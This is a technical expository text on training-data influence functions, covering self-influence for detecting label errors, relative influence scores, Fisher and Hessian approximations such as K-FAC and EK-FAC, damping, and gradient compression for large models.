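Someone who is cleaning a data set wants to see these examples first. Koh and Liang tested influence for this purpose with a logistic regression trained on the words in 4,147 emails from the Enron1 spam data. They flipped the labels of a random 10 per cent of the emails and simulated a reviewer who checks emails in a given order and corrects any flipped label. They compared ordering the emails by self-influence, which requires no test data, with ordering them by training loss, highest first, and at random. Over 40 repeats with different flipped labels, self-influence did better than both alternatives.

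The advantage of self-influence over training loss probably comes from the inputs. In logistic regression, self-influence is the squared error on the example times $x^\top H^{-1} x$. If the model fits two emails equally badly, they have the same training loss, but the one with rarer words has higher self-influence.

Benihaddadene and colleagues ran a similar test on 38 data sets with two tabular foundation models, networks that predict from labelled rows in their input. Because these rows don't change the network's parameters, the researchers fitted a ridge regression to its internal representations and computed self-influence there. After they corrupted 20 per cent of the labels, self-influence ranked a random corrupted row above a random clean one in 88 per cent of pairs for one network and 89 per cent for the other. On the second network, self-influence did significantly better than removing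 each row in turn and measuring the effect. It also did slightly better than each row's average influence on other examples, which ranked 86 per cent of pairs correctly.

The Hessian may matter less for finding wrong labels than for predicting the effect of removing examples. *f-INE* (2025) repeats the test on MNIST with 20 per cent wrong labels. Its proposed method recovered 3.83 per cent more of the errors on average than influence functions did, but beat TracIn by only 0.05 per cent. TracIn adds up dot products of gradients from several points in training and uses no Hessian, so its self-influence depends only on the lengths of the plain gradients.

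The direction of a gradient can also reveal a wrong label. According to *Detecting and Rectifying Noisy Labels* (2025), Dau and colleagues look for errors in large collections of source code by comparing each example with a reference set. They assume that the gradients of wrongly labelled examples are long and point away from those of normal ones, so a strongly negative score marks a likely error. One of their scores, Grad-Cos, is a cosine, which discards length but keeps this signal. A cosine cannot replace self-influence, though, because the cosine of any example's gradient with itself is 1.

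### Limiting how far the parameters move

The correction has to remove the advantage of length in a principled way, and Barshan and colleagues derive it from a constrained problem. If the trained parameters may move by at most a small distance $\delta$, which training example can change the test loss the most through a change in its weight? As an optimization problem, this is

$$\arg\max_i\;\max_{\varepsilon}\;\left|\ell(z_{\text{test}}; \hat\theta_{i,\varepsilon}) - \ell(z_{\text{test}}; \hat\theta)\right| \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\hat\theta_{i,\varepsilon} - \hat\theta\|^2 \le \delta^2,$$

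where $\hat\theta_{i,\varepsilon}$ are the parameters after example $i$ has gained weight $\varepsilon$. Plain influence compares the examples at equal changes in weight. Here each example may have a different change in weight, but all of them must respect the same limit on the movement of the parameters.

The proof treats the linear approximations from the derivation of influence as exact. The parameters then move by $-H^{-1}g_i\,\varepsilon$, and the test loss changes by $-\mathcal{I}(z_{\text{test}}, z_i)\,\varepsilon$. For a given training example, the quantity to maximize is $|\mathcal{I}(z_{\text{test}}, z_i)|\,|\varepsilon|$, which grows in proportion to $|\varepsilon|$. Its maximum must lie at the edge of the permitted range. The constraint becomes

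$$\|H^{-1}g_i\|\,|\varepsilon| \le \delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad |\varepsilon| \le \frac{\delta}{\|H^{-1}g_i\|}.$$

Inserting the largest permitted value gives a change in test loss of $\delta\,|\mathcal{I}(z_{\text{test}}, z_i)| / \|H^{-1}g_i\|$. Since $\delta$ is the same for every example, it does not affect which one wins. Barshan and colleagues define the θ-relative influence as the remaining ratio with its sign:

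$$\frac{\mathcal{I}(z_{\text{test}}, z_i)}{\|H^{-1}g_i\|}.$$

With $\delta = 0.01$, A's weight can change by up to 0.028, because its parameter change per unit of weight has length 0.36. This changes the test loss by 0.019. B's parameter change per unit of weight has length 6.01, so its weight can change by only 0.0017, which changes the test loss by 0.009. A now ranks above B because a much smaller change in B's weight reaches the limit.

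### Limiting how much the losses change

A limit on parameter distance treats all directions alike, although a step along a flat direction may barely affect any prediction while an equally long step along a steep one changes many. Barshan and colleagues therefore propose a second constraint, which limits the expected squared change in the loss:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\ell(z; \hat\theta_{i,\varepsilon}) - \ell(z; \hat\theta)\right)^2\right] \le \delta^2.$$

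To form this expectation, one picks a training input at random and draws a label for it from the model's own predicted probabilities. The loss must be the cross entropy. For this version, Barshan and colleagues also write influence with the Fisher information matrix in place of the Hessian. The Fisher matrix is the average outer product of loss gradients under the same random labels:

$$F = \mathbb{E}\left[g(z)\,g(z)^\top\right].$$

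By the linear approximation, the loss on any example $z$ changes by $-g(z)^\top F^{-1} g_i\,\varepsilon$. Squaring this and taking the expectation gives

$$\varepsilon^2\, g_i^\top F^{-1}\, \mathbb{E}\left[g(z)\,g(z)^\top\right] F^{-1} g_i = \varepsilon^2\, g_i^\top F^{-1} F F^{-1} g_i = \varepsilon^2\, g_i^\top F^{-1} g_i.$$

The last factor is the self-influence of the training example, $\mathcal{I}(z_i, z_i)$. The constraint therefore limits $|\varepsilon|$ to $\delta/\sqrt{\mathcal{I}(z_i, z_i)}$. The rest of the proof is as before. The objective is again linear in $|\varepsilon|$, the maximum lies at the edge, and dropping $\delta$ leaves the ℓ-relative influence

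$$\frac{\mathcal{I}(z_{\text{test}}, z_i)}{\sqrt{\mathcal{I}(z_i, z_i)}}.$$

Barshan and colleagues note that this constraint is equivalent to limiting the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the predictions of the original and reweighted models. For a small parameter change $\Delta$, the divergence is approximately $\tfrac12\Delta^\top F \Delta$. The two relative scores therefore come from the same argument but measure distance differently: θ-relative influence uses the size of the parameter change itself, $\Delta^\top\Delta$, while ℓ-relative influence uses its effect on the predictions, $\Delta^\top F\Delta$.

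Neither denominator depends on the test example, so one can compute both once for each training example and reuse them for every prediction, although this takes a lot of computation for a large network.

### When the Fisher matrix equals the Hessian

The ℓ-relative score above uses $F$, while the influence formula derived earlier uses $H$. The two matrices are closely related. Differentiating $\log p(y \mid x; \theta)$ twice gives

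$$\nabla^2 \log p = \frac{\nabla^2 p}{p} - (\nabla \log p)(\nabla \log p)^\top.$$

Now average over labels drawn from the model. The first term on the right becomes the sum of $\nabla^2 p$ over all labels, which is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1. What remains is

$$F = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla^2 \log p\right].$$

The Fisher matrix is therefore the Hessian that the average loss would have if the labels came from the model's predictions instead of the training set. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) explains that the Fisher matrix approaches the Hessian as the model's distribution approaches the true one. Barshan and colleagues rely on the same argument and report that, in their experience, they find similar examples with either matrix.

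In logistic regression without a penalty, the two are equal no matter how poor the model is. If the model gives one label a probability $p$ and the other $1-p$, the squared error is $(1-p)^2$ with probability $p$ and $p^2$ with probability $1-p$. The average is $p(1-p)$, which is also the example's weight in the Hessian. This weight does not depend on the example's actual label.

For a network with several layers, the difference has a simple form. Let $f_c$ be the network's output for class $c$ before the softmax function turns the outputs into probabilities, and let $r_{i,c}$ be the residual of example $i$ for that class. With cross-entropy loss,

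$$H - F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_c r_{i,c}\,\nabla^2 f_c(x_i; \hat\theta).$$

The difference between the matrices vanishes if all residuals are zero or if the outputs are linear in the parameters, as in logistic regression. Otherwise, apart from the effect of the second derivatives, the examples with the largest residuals contribute most to it. These are often the outliers and label errors that make a correction necessary, so the matrices may not agree closely on noisy data.

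ℓ-relative influence contains the square root of self-influence, which can be negative if the Hessian has negative eigenvalues. Replacing the Hessian with the Fisher matrix $F$ avoids this problem when $F$ is invertible, because $F$ is an average of outer products $gg^\top$ and has no negative eigenvalues. In an overparameterized network $F$ usually isn't invertible, so one still has to add damping.

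A third matrix, the empirical Fisher, is often also called the Fisher matrix. It averages the outer products of gradients for the observed labels, and *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (2019) distinguishes it from the Fisher matrix. The identity above fails for the empirical Fisher because the cancellation needs labels drawn from the model. Suppose a logistic regression gives a training example's label a probability of 0.01. That example contributes $0.0099\,xx^\top$ to the sum behind the Fisher matrix but $0.98\,xx^\top$ to the sum behind the empirical Fisher, 99 times as much. A mislabelled example thus adds a lot of apparent curvature along its own gradient, which makes its self-influence under the empirical Fisher misleadingly low.

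### Relative influence as a cosine

Dividing by length turns both scores into cosines. For θ-relative influence, one can also divide by $\|g_{\text{test}}\|$ without changing the ranking, because it is the same for every training example:

$$\frac{g_{\text{test}}^\top H^{-1}g_i}{\|g_{\text{test}}\|\,\|H^{-1}g_i\|} = \cos\left(g_{\text{test}},\, H^{-1}g_i\right).$$

This is the cosine between the test gradient and the direction the parameters move when the training example is given less weight. Barshan and colleagues describe the move from plain to relative influence as a switch from projection to cosine similarity. Plain influence projects the parameter change onto the test gradient, so a large change gives a high score even when the angle between the two is wide.

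ℓ-relative influence ranks training examples by a cosine under the inner product $\langle a, b\rangle = a^\top F^{-1} b$. In this geometry the length of a gradient is $\sqrt{g^\top F^{-1} g}$, and dividing by the lengths of both gradients gives

$$\frac{g_{\text{test}}^\top F^{-1} g_i}{\sqrt{g_{\text{test}}^\top F^{-1} g_{\text{test}}}\,\sqrt{g_i^\top F^{-1} g_i}} = \cos\left(F^{-1/2}g_{\text{test}},\, F^{-1/2}g_i\right).$$

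Hanawa and colleagues define relative influence as this cosine, with $H$ instead of $F$. They also arrive at it after finding that long vectors distort the dot-product scores. To correct each score, they suggest replacing the dot product with a cosine or a squared distance. Using a cosine turns influence into ℓ-relative influence and Grad-Dot into Grad-Cos.

If the test example is an exact copy of a training example, their whitened gradients are identical, so the cosine used in ℓ-relative influence is 1 and no other training example can score higher. With θ-relative influence, another training example can score higher than the copied one. For example, if the test example has A's gradient, $(0.8, 0.3)$, its θ-relative cosine with A is only 0.81. A training example with gradient $(3.2, 0.3)$ would get a cosine of 1, because multiplying that gradient by $H^{-1}$ gives $(0.8, 0.3)$.

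θ-relative influence also depends on the units of the parameters. Suppose one rewrites the two-parameter model so that the second parameter is a tenth of its old value and the model multiplies it by 10 wherever it is used. The predictions stay the same, and so do the influence scores of 0.7 and 5.5. But the second entry of every parameter change is now a tenth of what it was, and the θ-relative scores become 3.46 for A and 8.46 for B. The outlier wins again. In a network with rectified linear units one can do something similar by doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it. ℓ-relative influence is immune to such rewriting as long as there is no damping, because it measures changes in the predictions. I would therefore prefer it in principle, though Barshan and colleagues found that the two versions return visually similar images in practice.

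The ℓ-relative cosine can also be read as a correlation between losses. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) samples many parameter vectors near the trained one and measures the covariance between the losses on two examples. This covariance corresponds to influence, up to sign. Examples whose loss varies a lot can dominate it, so the paper also considers the correlation, which divides the covariance by the standard deviations of the two losses. If the parameters followed a normal distribution with covariance $H^{-1}$ and the losses were linear in the parameters, the covariance would be $g_{\text{test}}^\top H^{-1} g_i$ and the correlation would be exactly the ℓ-relative cosine. Two examples get a high score when small changes to the parameters tend to raise or lower both losses together.

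### A and B after the correction

| | A (typical) | B (outlier) |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | 0.70 | 5.50 |
| Length of parameter change $\lVert H^{-1}g_i\rVert$ | 0.36 | 6.01 |
| θ-relative influence | 1.94 | 0.92 |
| Square root of self-influence | 0.50 | 6.02 |
| ℓ-relative influence | 1.40 | 0.91 |
| Cosine of whitened gradients | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| Cosine of plain gradients (Grad-Cos) | 0.99 | 0.29 |

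A now ranks first under either correction. B still scores fairly high, even though its plain gradient is at an angle of 73 degrees to the test gradient. This is because the Hessian weighting increases the flatter second parameter's share of both gradients, which raises the cosine between them from 0.29 to 0.65. Normalizing removes the length of a whitened gradient but does not undo the stretching along flat directions.

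This can matter a great deal when a direction is almost flat. For example, a third parameter might have curvature 0.001, with a test gradient of $(2, 1, 0.1)$. A training example with gradient $(0, 0, 0.1)$ shares with the test example only a small entry for a parameter that hardly affects any loss. The plain cosine is only 0.04, but the cosine after whitening is 0.91. Damping of 0.01 would lower the whitened cosine to 0.56. As the damping grows far beyond every eigenvalue of the Hessian, the damped matrix approaches a multiple of the identity, and both relative scores rank the training examples as Grad-Cos does. The amount of damping thus determines where relative influence lies between the fully whitened cosine and the plain one.

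The choice of denominator also affects the ranking. *FrED* (2026), which estimates the influence of training data on diffusion models (a type of image generator), includes a θ-relative score and Hammoudeh and Lowd's renormalized influence among its baselines. Renormalized influence adjusts for the length of the plain training gradient, $\|g_i\|$. Dividing influence by this length gives 0.82 for A and 0.90 for B, so the outlier B still ranks first. Unlike the denominators of relative influence, this length doesn't account for how much the inverse Hessian stretches B's gradient.

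### Support vectors

The effect of normalizing is easy to see in a support vector machine, because the inverse Hessian stretches all directions equally. The machine computes $s = y\,\langle w, \psi(x)\rangle$, where $\psi$ maps an input to a feature vector and $w$ holds the parameters. The gradient of the hinge loss is $-y\,\psi(x)$ when $s$ is below 1 and zero when it is above. The training examples inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary are the support vectors, and all others have zero influence. Only the penalty on the parameters contributes to the Hessian, so the Hessian is a multiple of the identity.

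Barshan and colleagues work out the ranking for this case. With the kernel $K(x, x') = \langle\psi(x), \psi(x')\rangle$, influence ranks the support vectors by

$$y_i\, y_{\text{test}}\, K(x_i, x_{\text{test}}),$$

and ℓ-relative influence ranks them by

$$\frac{y_i\, y_{\text{test}}\, K(x_i, x_{\text{test}})}{\sqrt{K(x_i, x_i)}}.$$

The denominator is the length of the training example's feature vector, so the correction is equivalent to rescaling each training feature vector to length 1 before computing influence. Suppose the features are the raw inputs and the test input is $(1, 1)$. Under influence, a support vector $(4, 1)$ with the same label scores 5, while an exact copy of the test input scores 2. After the correction, they score 1.21 and 1.41, so the copy ranks higher. If the test example has zero hinge loss, all the scores are zero and the training examples can't be ranked.

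Badly misclassified examples have no special advantage under the hinge loss, because its slope is the same just inside the margin and far on the wrong side. Their gradients therefore differ in length only because their inputs do. With a radial basis function kernel, $K(x, x) = 1$ for every input, so these differences disappear too, and plain and relative influence give the same ranking. This fits Koh and Liang's finding that influence largely agreed with resemblance to the test example for their support vector machine with that kernel, although they used a smoothed hinge loss.

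### What the relative scores no longer measure

Relative influence does not estimate the effect of removing an example. In the two-parameter model, removing B raises the test loss far more than removing A. A user who asks which example changed the prediction most should therefore see B, but both relative scores rank A first. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) proposes a different correction, which aims to estimate the effect of removal more accurately. Its method is also called RIF, the abbreviation that Hanawa and colleagues' paper uses for relative influence.

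Relative influence estimates a ratio. Barshan and colleagues describe its two scores as approximations to the change in test loss after leave-one-out retraining, divided in one score by the size of the parameter change and in the other by the size of the changes in loss across the training set. The estimated ratio can be more robust than the estimates of its parts. For example, removing B from the linear regression moves the parameters in the predicted direction, but 1.57 times as far as predicted. To first order, the test loss also changes by 1.57 times the predicted amount, so the errors cancel in the ratio.

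The derivation maximizes the absolute change in test loss, so the top-ranked training example could be one that strongly harms the prediction. In their experiments, Barshan and colleagues instead rank by positive influence, which makes sense for showing a user what supports a prediction. The derivation can accommodate this if one allows only increases in weight and looks for the largest fall in test loss. The most negative examples in a normalized ranking are still useful for studying mistakes. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) applies Grad-Cos to an image of a sheep that a network misclassified as a dog, and finds that the training images most harmful to the correct label are one of a dalmatian and one of a dog with a sheep.

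ℓ-relative influence has a more serious weakness when the model fits a training example almost perfectly. Suppose a training example D has the gradient $(0.002, 0.001)$, which points in the same direction as the test gradient but is a thousandth as long. Its influence is 0.002, and removing it would raise the test loss by about 0.00002. Its ℓ-relative influence is 1.41, slightly above A's 1.40, so D becomes the explanation even though removing it would hardly change the prediction. This is acceptable if the user wants a similar example. It is harder to defend if the question is Barshan and colleagues' own, about changes in weight, because reaching the same limit on the expected change in loss takes 354 times as much extra weight for D as for A.

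## Computing the two scores in a neural network

Inverting the Hessian of a model with two parameters takes one line of arithmetic. A model with $P$ parameters has a $P \times P$ Hessian, which takes up $4P^2$ bytes at four bytes per entry and quickly becomes too large to store as $P$ grows.

| Parameters | Entries in the Hessian | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 24,000 | 576 million | 2.3 GB |
| 2 million | 4 trillion | 16 TB |
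| 1 billion | $10^{18}$ | 4 million TB |

The first row is about the size of the convolutional network that Barshan and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The second is close to MobileNetV2, an image classifier with 2.2 million parameters. Hanawa and colleagues left influence out of their comparison on that network because of its computational demands. Computing time grows even faster than memory. According to Koh and Liang, forming and inverting the matrix takes on the order of $nP^2 + P^3$ operations.

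Practical methods either compute the product of the inverse Hessian and one vector, or replace the Hessian with a matrix that is easy to invert. Plain influence can be computed with the first approach alone, but relative influence generally needs the second as well.

### Solving for one vector

The product of the Hessian with a vector $v$ doesn't require the Hessian itself. If $\bar g(\theta)$ is the gradient of the average training loss, then

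$$Hv = \nabla_\theta\left(\bar g(\theta)^\top v\right).$$

The software computes the gradient, takes its dot product with $v$, and differentiates the resulting number. For one training example, this takes about as long as computing the example's gradient.

Conjugate gradients, a standard method for solving linear equations, needs only such products. The vector $H^{-1}g_{\text{test}}$ minimizes

$$\tfrac12 t^\top H t - g_{\text{test}}^\top t,$$

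because the gradient of this expression, $Ht - g_{\text{test}}$, is zero there. The method starts from a guess and moves towards the minimum, choosing each direction so that it doesn't undo the progress made along earlier ones. In the two-parameter model, where $H$ has diagonal entries 4 and 1 and the test gradient is $(2, 1)$, the first step from zero reaches $(0.59, 0.29)$ and the second reaches the exact answer, $(0.5, 1)$. With $P$ parameters an exact answer can take $P$ steps, though far fewer often give a good approximation. Every step goes through the whole training set.

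LiSSA, which Koh and Liang adapted from work on optimization, uses one randomly chosen training example per step instead. It builds on the geometric series $1/h = 1 + (1-h) + (1-h)^2 + \dots$, which also holds for matrices with eigenvalues between 0 and 1. Starting from $u_0 = g_{\text{test}}$, the recursion is

$$u_j = g_{\text{test}} + (I - H_{s_j})\,u_{j-1},$$

where $H_{s_j}$ is the Hessian of the loss on the example drawn at step $j$. Koh and Liang scale the loss down if necessary, so that no example's curvature exceeds 1, and average several runs to reduce the noise. For their digit classifier they used ten runs of 5,000 steps, which makes 50,000 Hessian-vector products. Ten steps of conjugate gradients on the same 55,000 training images would need eleven times as many. Even a single run of LiSSA, though noisier, identified the most influential images.

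The recursion converges slowly along flat directions. Dividing the two-parameter Hessian by 5 gives curvatures of 0.8 and 0.2. If every step used the full Hessian, five terms of the series would recover 99.97 per cent of the answer along the first parameter but only 67 per cent along the second. Along a third parameter with curvature 0.001 before scaling, 5,000 terms would recover 63 per cent.

Conjugate gradients can also fail if the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue, because the quadratic above then has no minimum for the method to converge to. This may have happened in *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026), a study of models that process images and text. With the raw Hessian, none of the ten training examples ranked most influential after 10 iterations were in the top ten after 160.

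A common remedy is to replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, which drops the part of the Hessian that can produce negative curvature. This matrix equals the Fisher matrix $F$ for classifiers trained with cross-entropy. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) describes replacing the Hessian in this way, with damping, as standard practice.

### Why the denominator costs more

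The influence formula contains one test gradient and many training gradients, and Koh and Liang exploit this by computing

$$s_{\text{test}} = H^{-1}g_{\text{test}}$$

once. The influence of each training example is then the dot product $s_{\text{test}}^\top g_i$. In the two-parameter model, $s_{\text{test}} = (0.5, 1)$ gives 0.7 for A and 5.5 for B without any further use of the Hessian. A ranking of the whole training set thus takes one solve, plus a gradient and a dot product for every training example.

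The denominators of relative influence are $\|H^{-1}g_i\|$ and $\sqrt{g_i^\top H^{-1}g_i}$. Both apply the inverse Hessian to a training gradient, so $s_{\text{test}}$ cannot be used to compute them. For the digit classifier, running LiSSA with the same settings on each of the 55,000 training images would take 2.75 billion Hessian-vector products, compared with 50,000 for one test image. This computation is needed only once, but it would hardly be worthwhile for a user who wants to explain a handful of predictions.

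Barshan and colleagues instead precompute the denominators with block-diagonal approximations to the Hessian, motivated mostly by the K-FAC method. They can then use $s_{\text{test}}$ for the numerator as usual.

Relative influence is no longer exactly a cosine if the numerator and denominator use different approximations of the Hessian. Suppose the numerator uses the correct Hessian, which is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, while the denominator uses 4 and 2. A training example identical to the test example, with gradient $(2, 1)$, then has an ℓ-relative influence of 1.63, but one with gradient $(1, 1)$ scores higher, at 1.73. With the correct Hessian in both places, the scores would be 1.41 and 1.34. Using the same approximation throughout guarantees that an exact copy ranks first, even if the approximation is poor.

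### K-FAC for one layer

Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC), a method from research on faster training, makes the Fisher matrix easy to invert. It first drops all interactions between layers, which leaves one block of the matrix per layer, and then factors each block into two small matrices.

Take a linear layer that multiplies its input activations $a$ by a weight matrix $W$. If $\delta$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs, the gradient with respect to the weights is the outer product $\delta a^\top$. The layer's block of the Fisher matrix is the average of $(aa^\top) \otimes (\delta\delta^\top)$, where the Kronecker product $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. K-FAC replaces the average of the product with the product of the averages. If $A$ is the average of $aa^\top$ and $S$ is the average of $\delta\delta^\top$,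 the block becomes

$$F_{\text{layer}} \approx A \otimes S.$$

The inverse of $A \otimes S$ is $A^{-1} \otimes S^{-1}$, so one only has to invert $A$ and $S$. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full block has $10^{12}$ entries and takes 4 TB, while $A$ and $S$ take 4 MB each.

Without damping, the layer's contribution to self-influence also splits in two:

$$\left(a_i^\top A^{-1} a_i\right)\left(\delta_i^\top S^{-1}\delta_i\right).$$

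The first factor is large when the layer's input is unusual, and the second is large when the error signal is unusual, much like leverage and the squared residual in ridge regression. Adding the products of these factors over the layers gives the squared denominator of ℓ-relative influence, and takes little more computation than one gradient per training example. In layers that process many positions at once, such as the words of a text, the gradient is a sum of outer products, so the layer's term no longer splits into two factors, but the factored inverse still applies.

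The product of averages is correct if activations and output gradients are independent, which they usually aren't. Consider a layer with a single weight. For half the examples $a = 1$ and $\delta = 3$, and for the other half $a = 3$ and $\delta = 1$. The true curvature is the average of $a^2\delta^2$, which is 9. K-FAC multiplies the average of $a^2$ by the average of $\delta^2$ and gets $5 \times 5 = 25$.

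Eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC, or EK-FAC, corrects part of this error. It computes the eigenvectors of $A$ and $S$, which together define a set of directions for the layer's weights. It expresses the gradients in these directions and uses the mean square of each coordinate as the curvature in that direction, instead of the product of two eigenvalues. For the single weight, this gives the correct value of 9. EK-FAC doesn't correct the directions, which can be wrong in a larger layer.

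### The price of approximation

In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) measured how much each of these steps matters. They trained small networks on 1,617 images of handwritten digits and retrained them about 5,000 times per setting on random halves of the data. They scored each method by the rank correlation between its predictions and the outputs of the retrained networks. The exact Hessian generally did best, closely followed by the full Gauss–Newton matrix, then its block-diagonal version, EK-FAC and K-FAC.

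In an eight-layer network, the last step, from EK-FAC to K-FAC, caused about 60 per cent of the total error in the curvature after 10 epochs (passes through the training data) and 41 per cent after 1,000. But the step that adds the most error to the curvature doesn't always cause the largest loss in the scores. Replacing the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix accounted for under 4 per cent of the curvature error after 10 epochs, but 72 per cent of the drop in correlation. After 1,000 epochs, its share of the drop was only 5 per cent. This decrease agrees with the formula for $H - F$, whose terms shrink along with the residuals.

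Sindlinger and colleagues found no clear benefit from the eigenvalue correction when retrieving relevant training text for small language models, so they kept plain K-FAC. They tested the correction on compressed gradients and evaluated retrieval rather than the effect of retraining, so both results can be right. EK-FAC needs an additional pass over the training data, which may not be worth it for every use.

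Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, combine the two approaches in a method called ASTRA. An iterative solver becomes exact if it runs long enough, but flat directions make it slow. EK-FAC is fast, but more computation can't remove its error. ASTRA uses the EK-FAC matrix $\hat F$ to rescale each step of the solver:

$$u_{k+1} = u_k - \alpha\,(\hat F + \tilde\lambda I)^{-1}\left[(F + \lambda I)\,u_k - g_{\text{test}}\right].$$

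The bracketed term is the remaining error in the equation, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\lambda$ and $\tilde\lambda$ are damping terms. With $\alpha = 1$ and equal damping, the first step from zero gives the EK-FAC solution, and later steps improve on it. If EK-FAC overestimates the curvature of a flat direction by a quarter, each full step reduces the error in that direction to a fifth of its previous size, however flat the direction is.

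In practice, Wang and colleagues take much smaller steps and estimate $F$ from random batches. ASTRA still usually converged in fewer than 200 iterations, where an ordinary solver may need thousands. In many settings, its scores had a rank correlation of around 0.5 with the results of retraining. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the correlation reached 0.6 after averaging the scores over several trained networks, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC. EK-FAC makes extra simplifying assumptions about convolutional layers. Some of the mismatch between influence scores and retraining therefore comes from solver error.

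ASTRA makes the numerator more accurate by running a few hundred extra iterations per test example. It would need to run those iterations for every training example to compute the denominators of relative influence, so the amount of computation remains a problem.

### Damping

Damping replaces $H$ with $H + \lambda I$, which adds $\lambda$ to every eigenvalue. This makes zero eigenvalues positive, and negative ones too if $\lambda$ exceeds the magnitude of the most negative. Damping is equivalent to penalizing the squared distance from the trained parameters, which keeps them from moving far along a flat direction. Barshan and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.001$ for a logistic regression on MNIST digits and for a network that guesses the language of a surname, and $\lambda = 0.1$ for the convolutional network on CIFAR-10.

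For a diagonal Hessian with entries $h_k$, the damped influence is

$$\sum_k \frac{g_{\text{test},k}\,g_{i,k}}{h_k + \lambda} = \frac{1}{\lambda}\left[g_{\text{test}}^\top g_i - \sum_k \frac{h_k}{h_k + \lambda}\,g_{\text{test},k}\,g_{i,k}\right].$$

The second form corrects Grad-Dot by removing most of the contribution from directions with curvature far above the damping term $\lambda$ and little of it from directions with curvature far below $\lambda$. As $\lambda$ grows beyond every $h_k$, the correction vanishes and the ranking becomes that of Grad-Dot.

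The path between the two extremes needn't be smooth. The next table adds a third parameter, with curvature 0.001, to the two-parameter model. The test example and A both have a gradient of 0.1 with respect to it, while B has a gradient of zero.

| Damping $\lambda$ | Influence of A | Influence of B | B divided by A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.70 | 5.50 | 0.51 |
| 0.001 | 5.70 | 5.49 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 0.76 | 4.97 | 6.5 |
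| 10 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 2.8 |
| Grad-Dot | 1.91 | 4.00 | 2.1 |

With no damping, A ranks first because of the third parameter. The two values that Barshan and colleagues used give opposite rankings here.

Real networks have many such flat directions. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that usually a few eigenvalues are large and most are near zero. With moderate damping, the score may therefore be mostly Grad-Dot with less weight on the steepest directions. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* reports a similar effect for the empirical Fisher matrix. That matrix has no curvature outside the span of the gradients used to build it, so the damped inverse scales all directions outside that span equally, and the scores approach a rescaled Grad-Dot.

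Flat directions can carry useful information, so heavy damping may make the scores less accurate. When Wang and colleagues discarded directions with low curvature on two sets of small images, the correlation with retraining fell substantially. They also show that stopping an iterative solver after $J$ steps of size $\alpha$ has the effect of damping by about $1/(\alpha J)$. Stopping after 5,000 steps of size 0.2, for example, is roughly like adding 0.001 to every eigenvalue. Two studies that report the same $\lambda$ may therefore have used different effective amounts of damping.

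### Using only the last layer

Computing the scores from the last layer's parameters alone takes less computation. Barshan and colleagues did this for the surname network, a recurrent network that reads names letter by letter, as Koh and Liang had done for Inception. If the last layer maps 512 features to 10 classes, it has 5,120 weights, and its Hessian takes about 100 MB. One can invert this matrix directly, and multiplying the inverse by all the training gradients gives every denominator of relative influence at once.

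The shortcut left nothing out for Koh and Liang's Inception network, because they had trained only the final layer. In a network trained end to end, it measures a training example's effect on the final decision rule but leaves out its effect on the features. Two training images with the same label and the same final features get identical scores, even if one would have changed the earlier layers far more. The scores may suit a user who wants similar cases, but they are a weak basis for predicting the effect of removing an example.

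Some recent work on language models uses only a subset of the network's parameters. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) fits EK-FAC to the layers of the multilayer perceptrons, the blocks that process each word position separately. This retains information from many depths of the network but omits the parameters that move information between words.

### Compressing the training gradients

Even if the inverse takes little compute, computing scores for a new test example requires the gradient of every training example. Storing these gradients avoids recomputing them, but one gradient of a model with 8 billion parameters takes 16 GB in half precision, so a million of them would take 16 million GB.

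Random projection shrinks the gradients while preserving their dot products on average. *Traceprop* (2026) estimates that an ordinary projection matrix would take up tens of gigabytes for a model with a billion parameters. The usual solution is to project the two vectors in the outer product $\delta a^\top$ separately before multiplying them, so that the full gradient is never held in memory. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) projects each vector to 32 numbers, which leaves $32 \times 32 = 1{,}024$ numbers per layer. It then uses LoRIF, a method from Li and colleagues, to approximate this small matrix by a single outer product, which reduces storage to 64 numbers per layer.

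The last step loses no information for an image classifier's linear layer, where the gradient is already a single outer product, but it does for a text, where the gradient is a sum over many words. Li and colleagues found that, with a fixed amount of storage, larger projections with a crude approximation still predicted retraining better than smaller projections with a fine one. In one test, LoRIF took 7 seconds to score 233,000 training examples against 1,000 test examples. LoGRA, an earlier method with the same kind of projection, took 211 seconds and spent 96 per cent of that time loading gradients. The largest experiment covered a model with 70 billion parameters and 3.8 million training examples.

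In *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026) choose which directions to keep instead of drawing them at random. They prove that, when future test examples are unknown, the best linear compression in a certain worst-case sense keeps the principal components of the whitened gradients $H^{-1/2}g_i$. Their method approximates these components using EK-FAC, then stores only the sign of each coordinate and one number per layer for the average size.

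On GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, this compression method predicted the results of retraining better than other methods that used sixteen times the storage. On models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, it used less than 16 KB per example and was competitive with methods that used over 100 times as much. The tests on these larger models compared the compressed results with uncompressed EK-FAC influence, so they measure how much accuracy is lost in compression, not whether EK-FAC itself is accurate.

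Storing whitened gradients would also solve the denominator problem. The length of $H^{-1/2}g_i$ is the denominator of ℓ-relative influence, so one could record it as a single extra number before reducing the coordinates to signs. Relative influence would then require almost no more computation or storage than influence. Sindlinger and colleagues already normalize similarly by taking the cosine between compressed gradients after the K-FAC correction.

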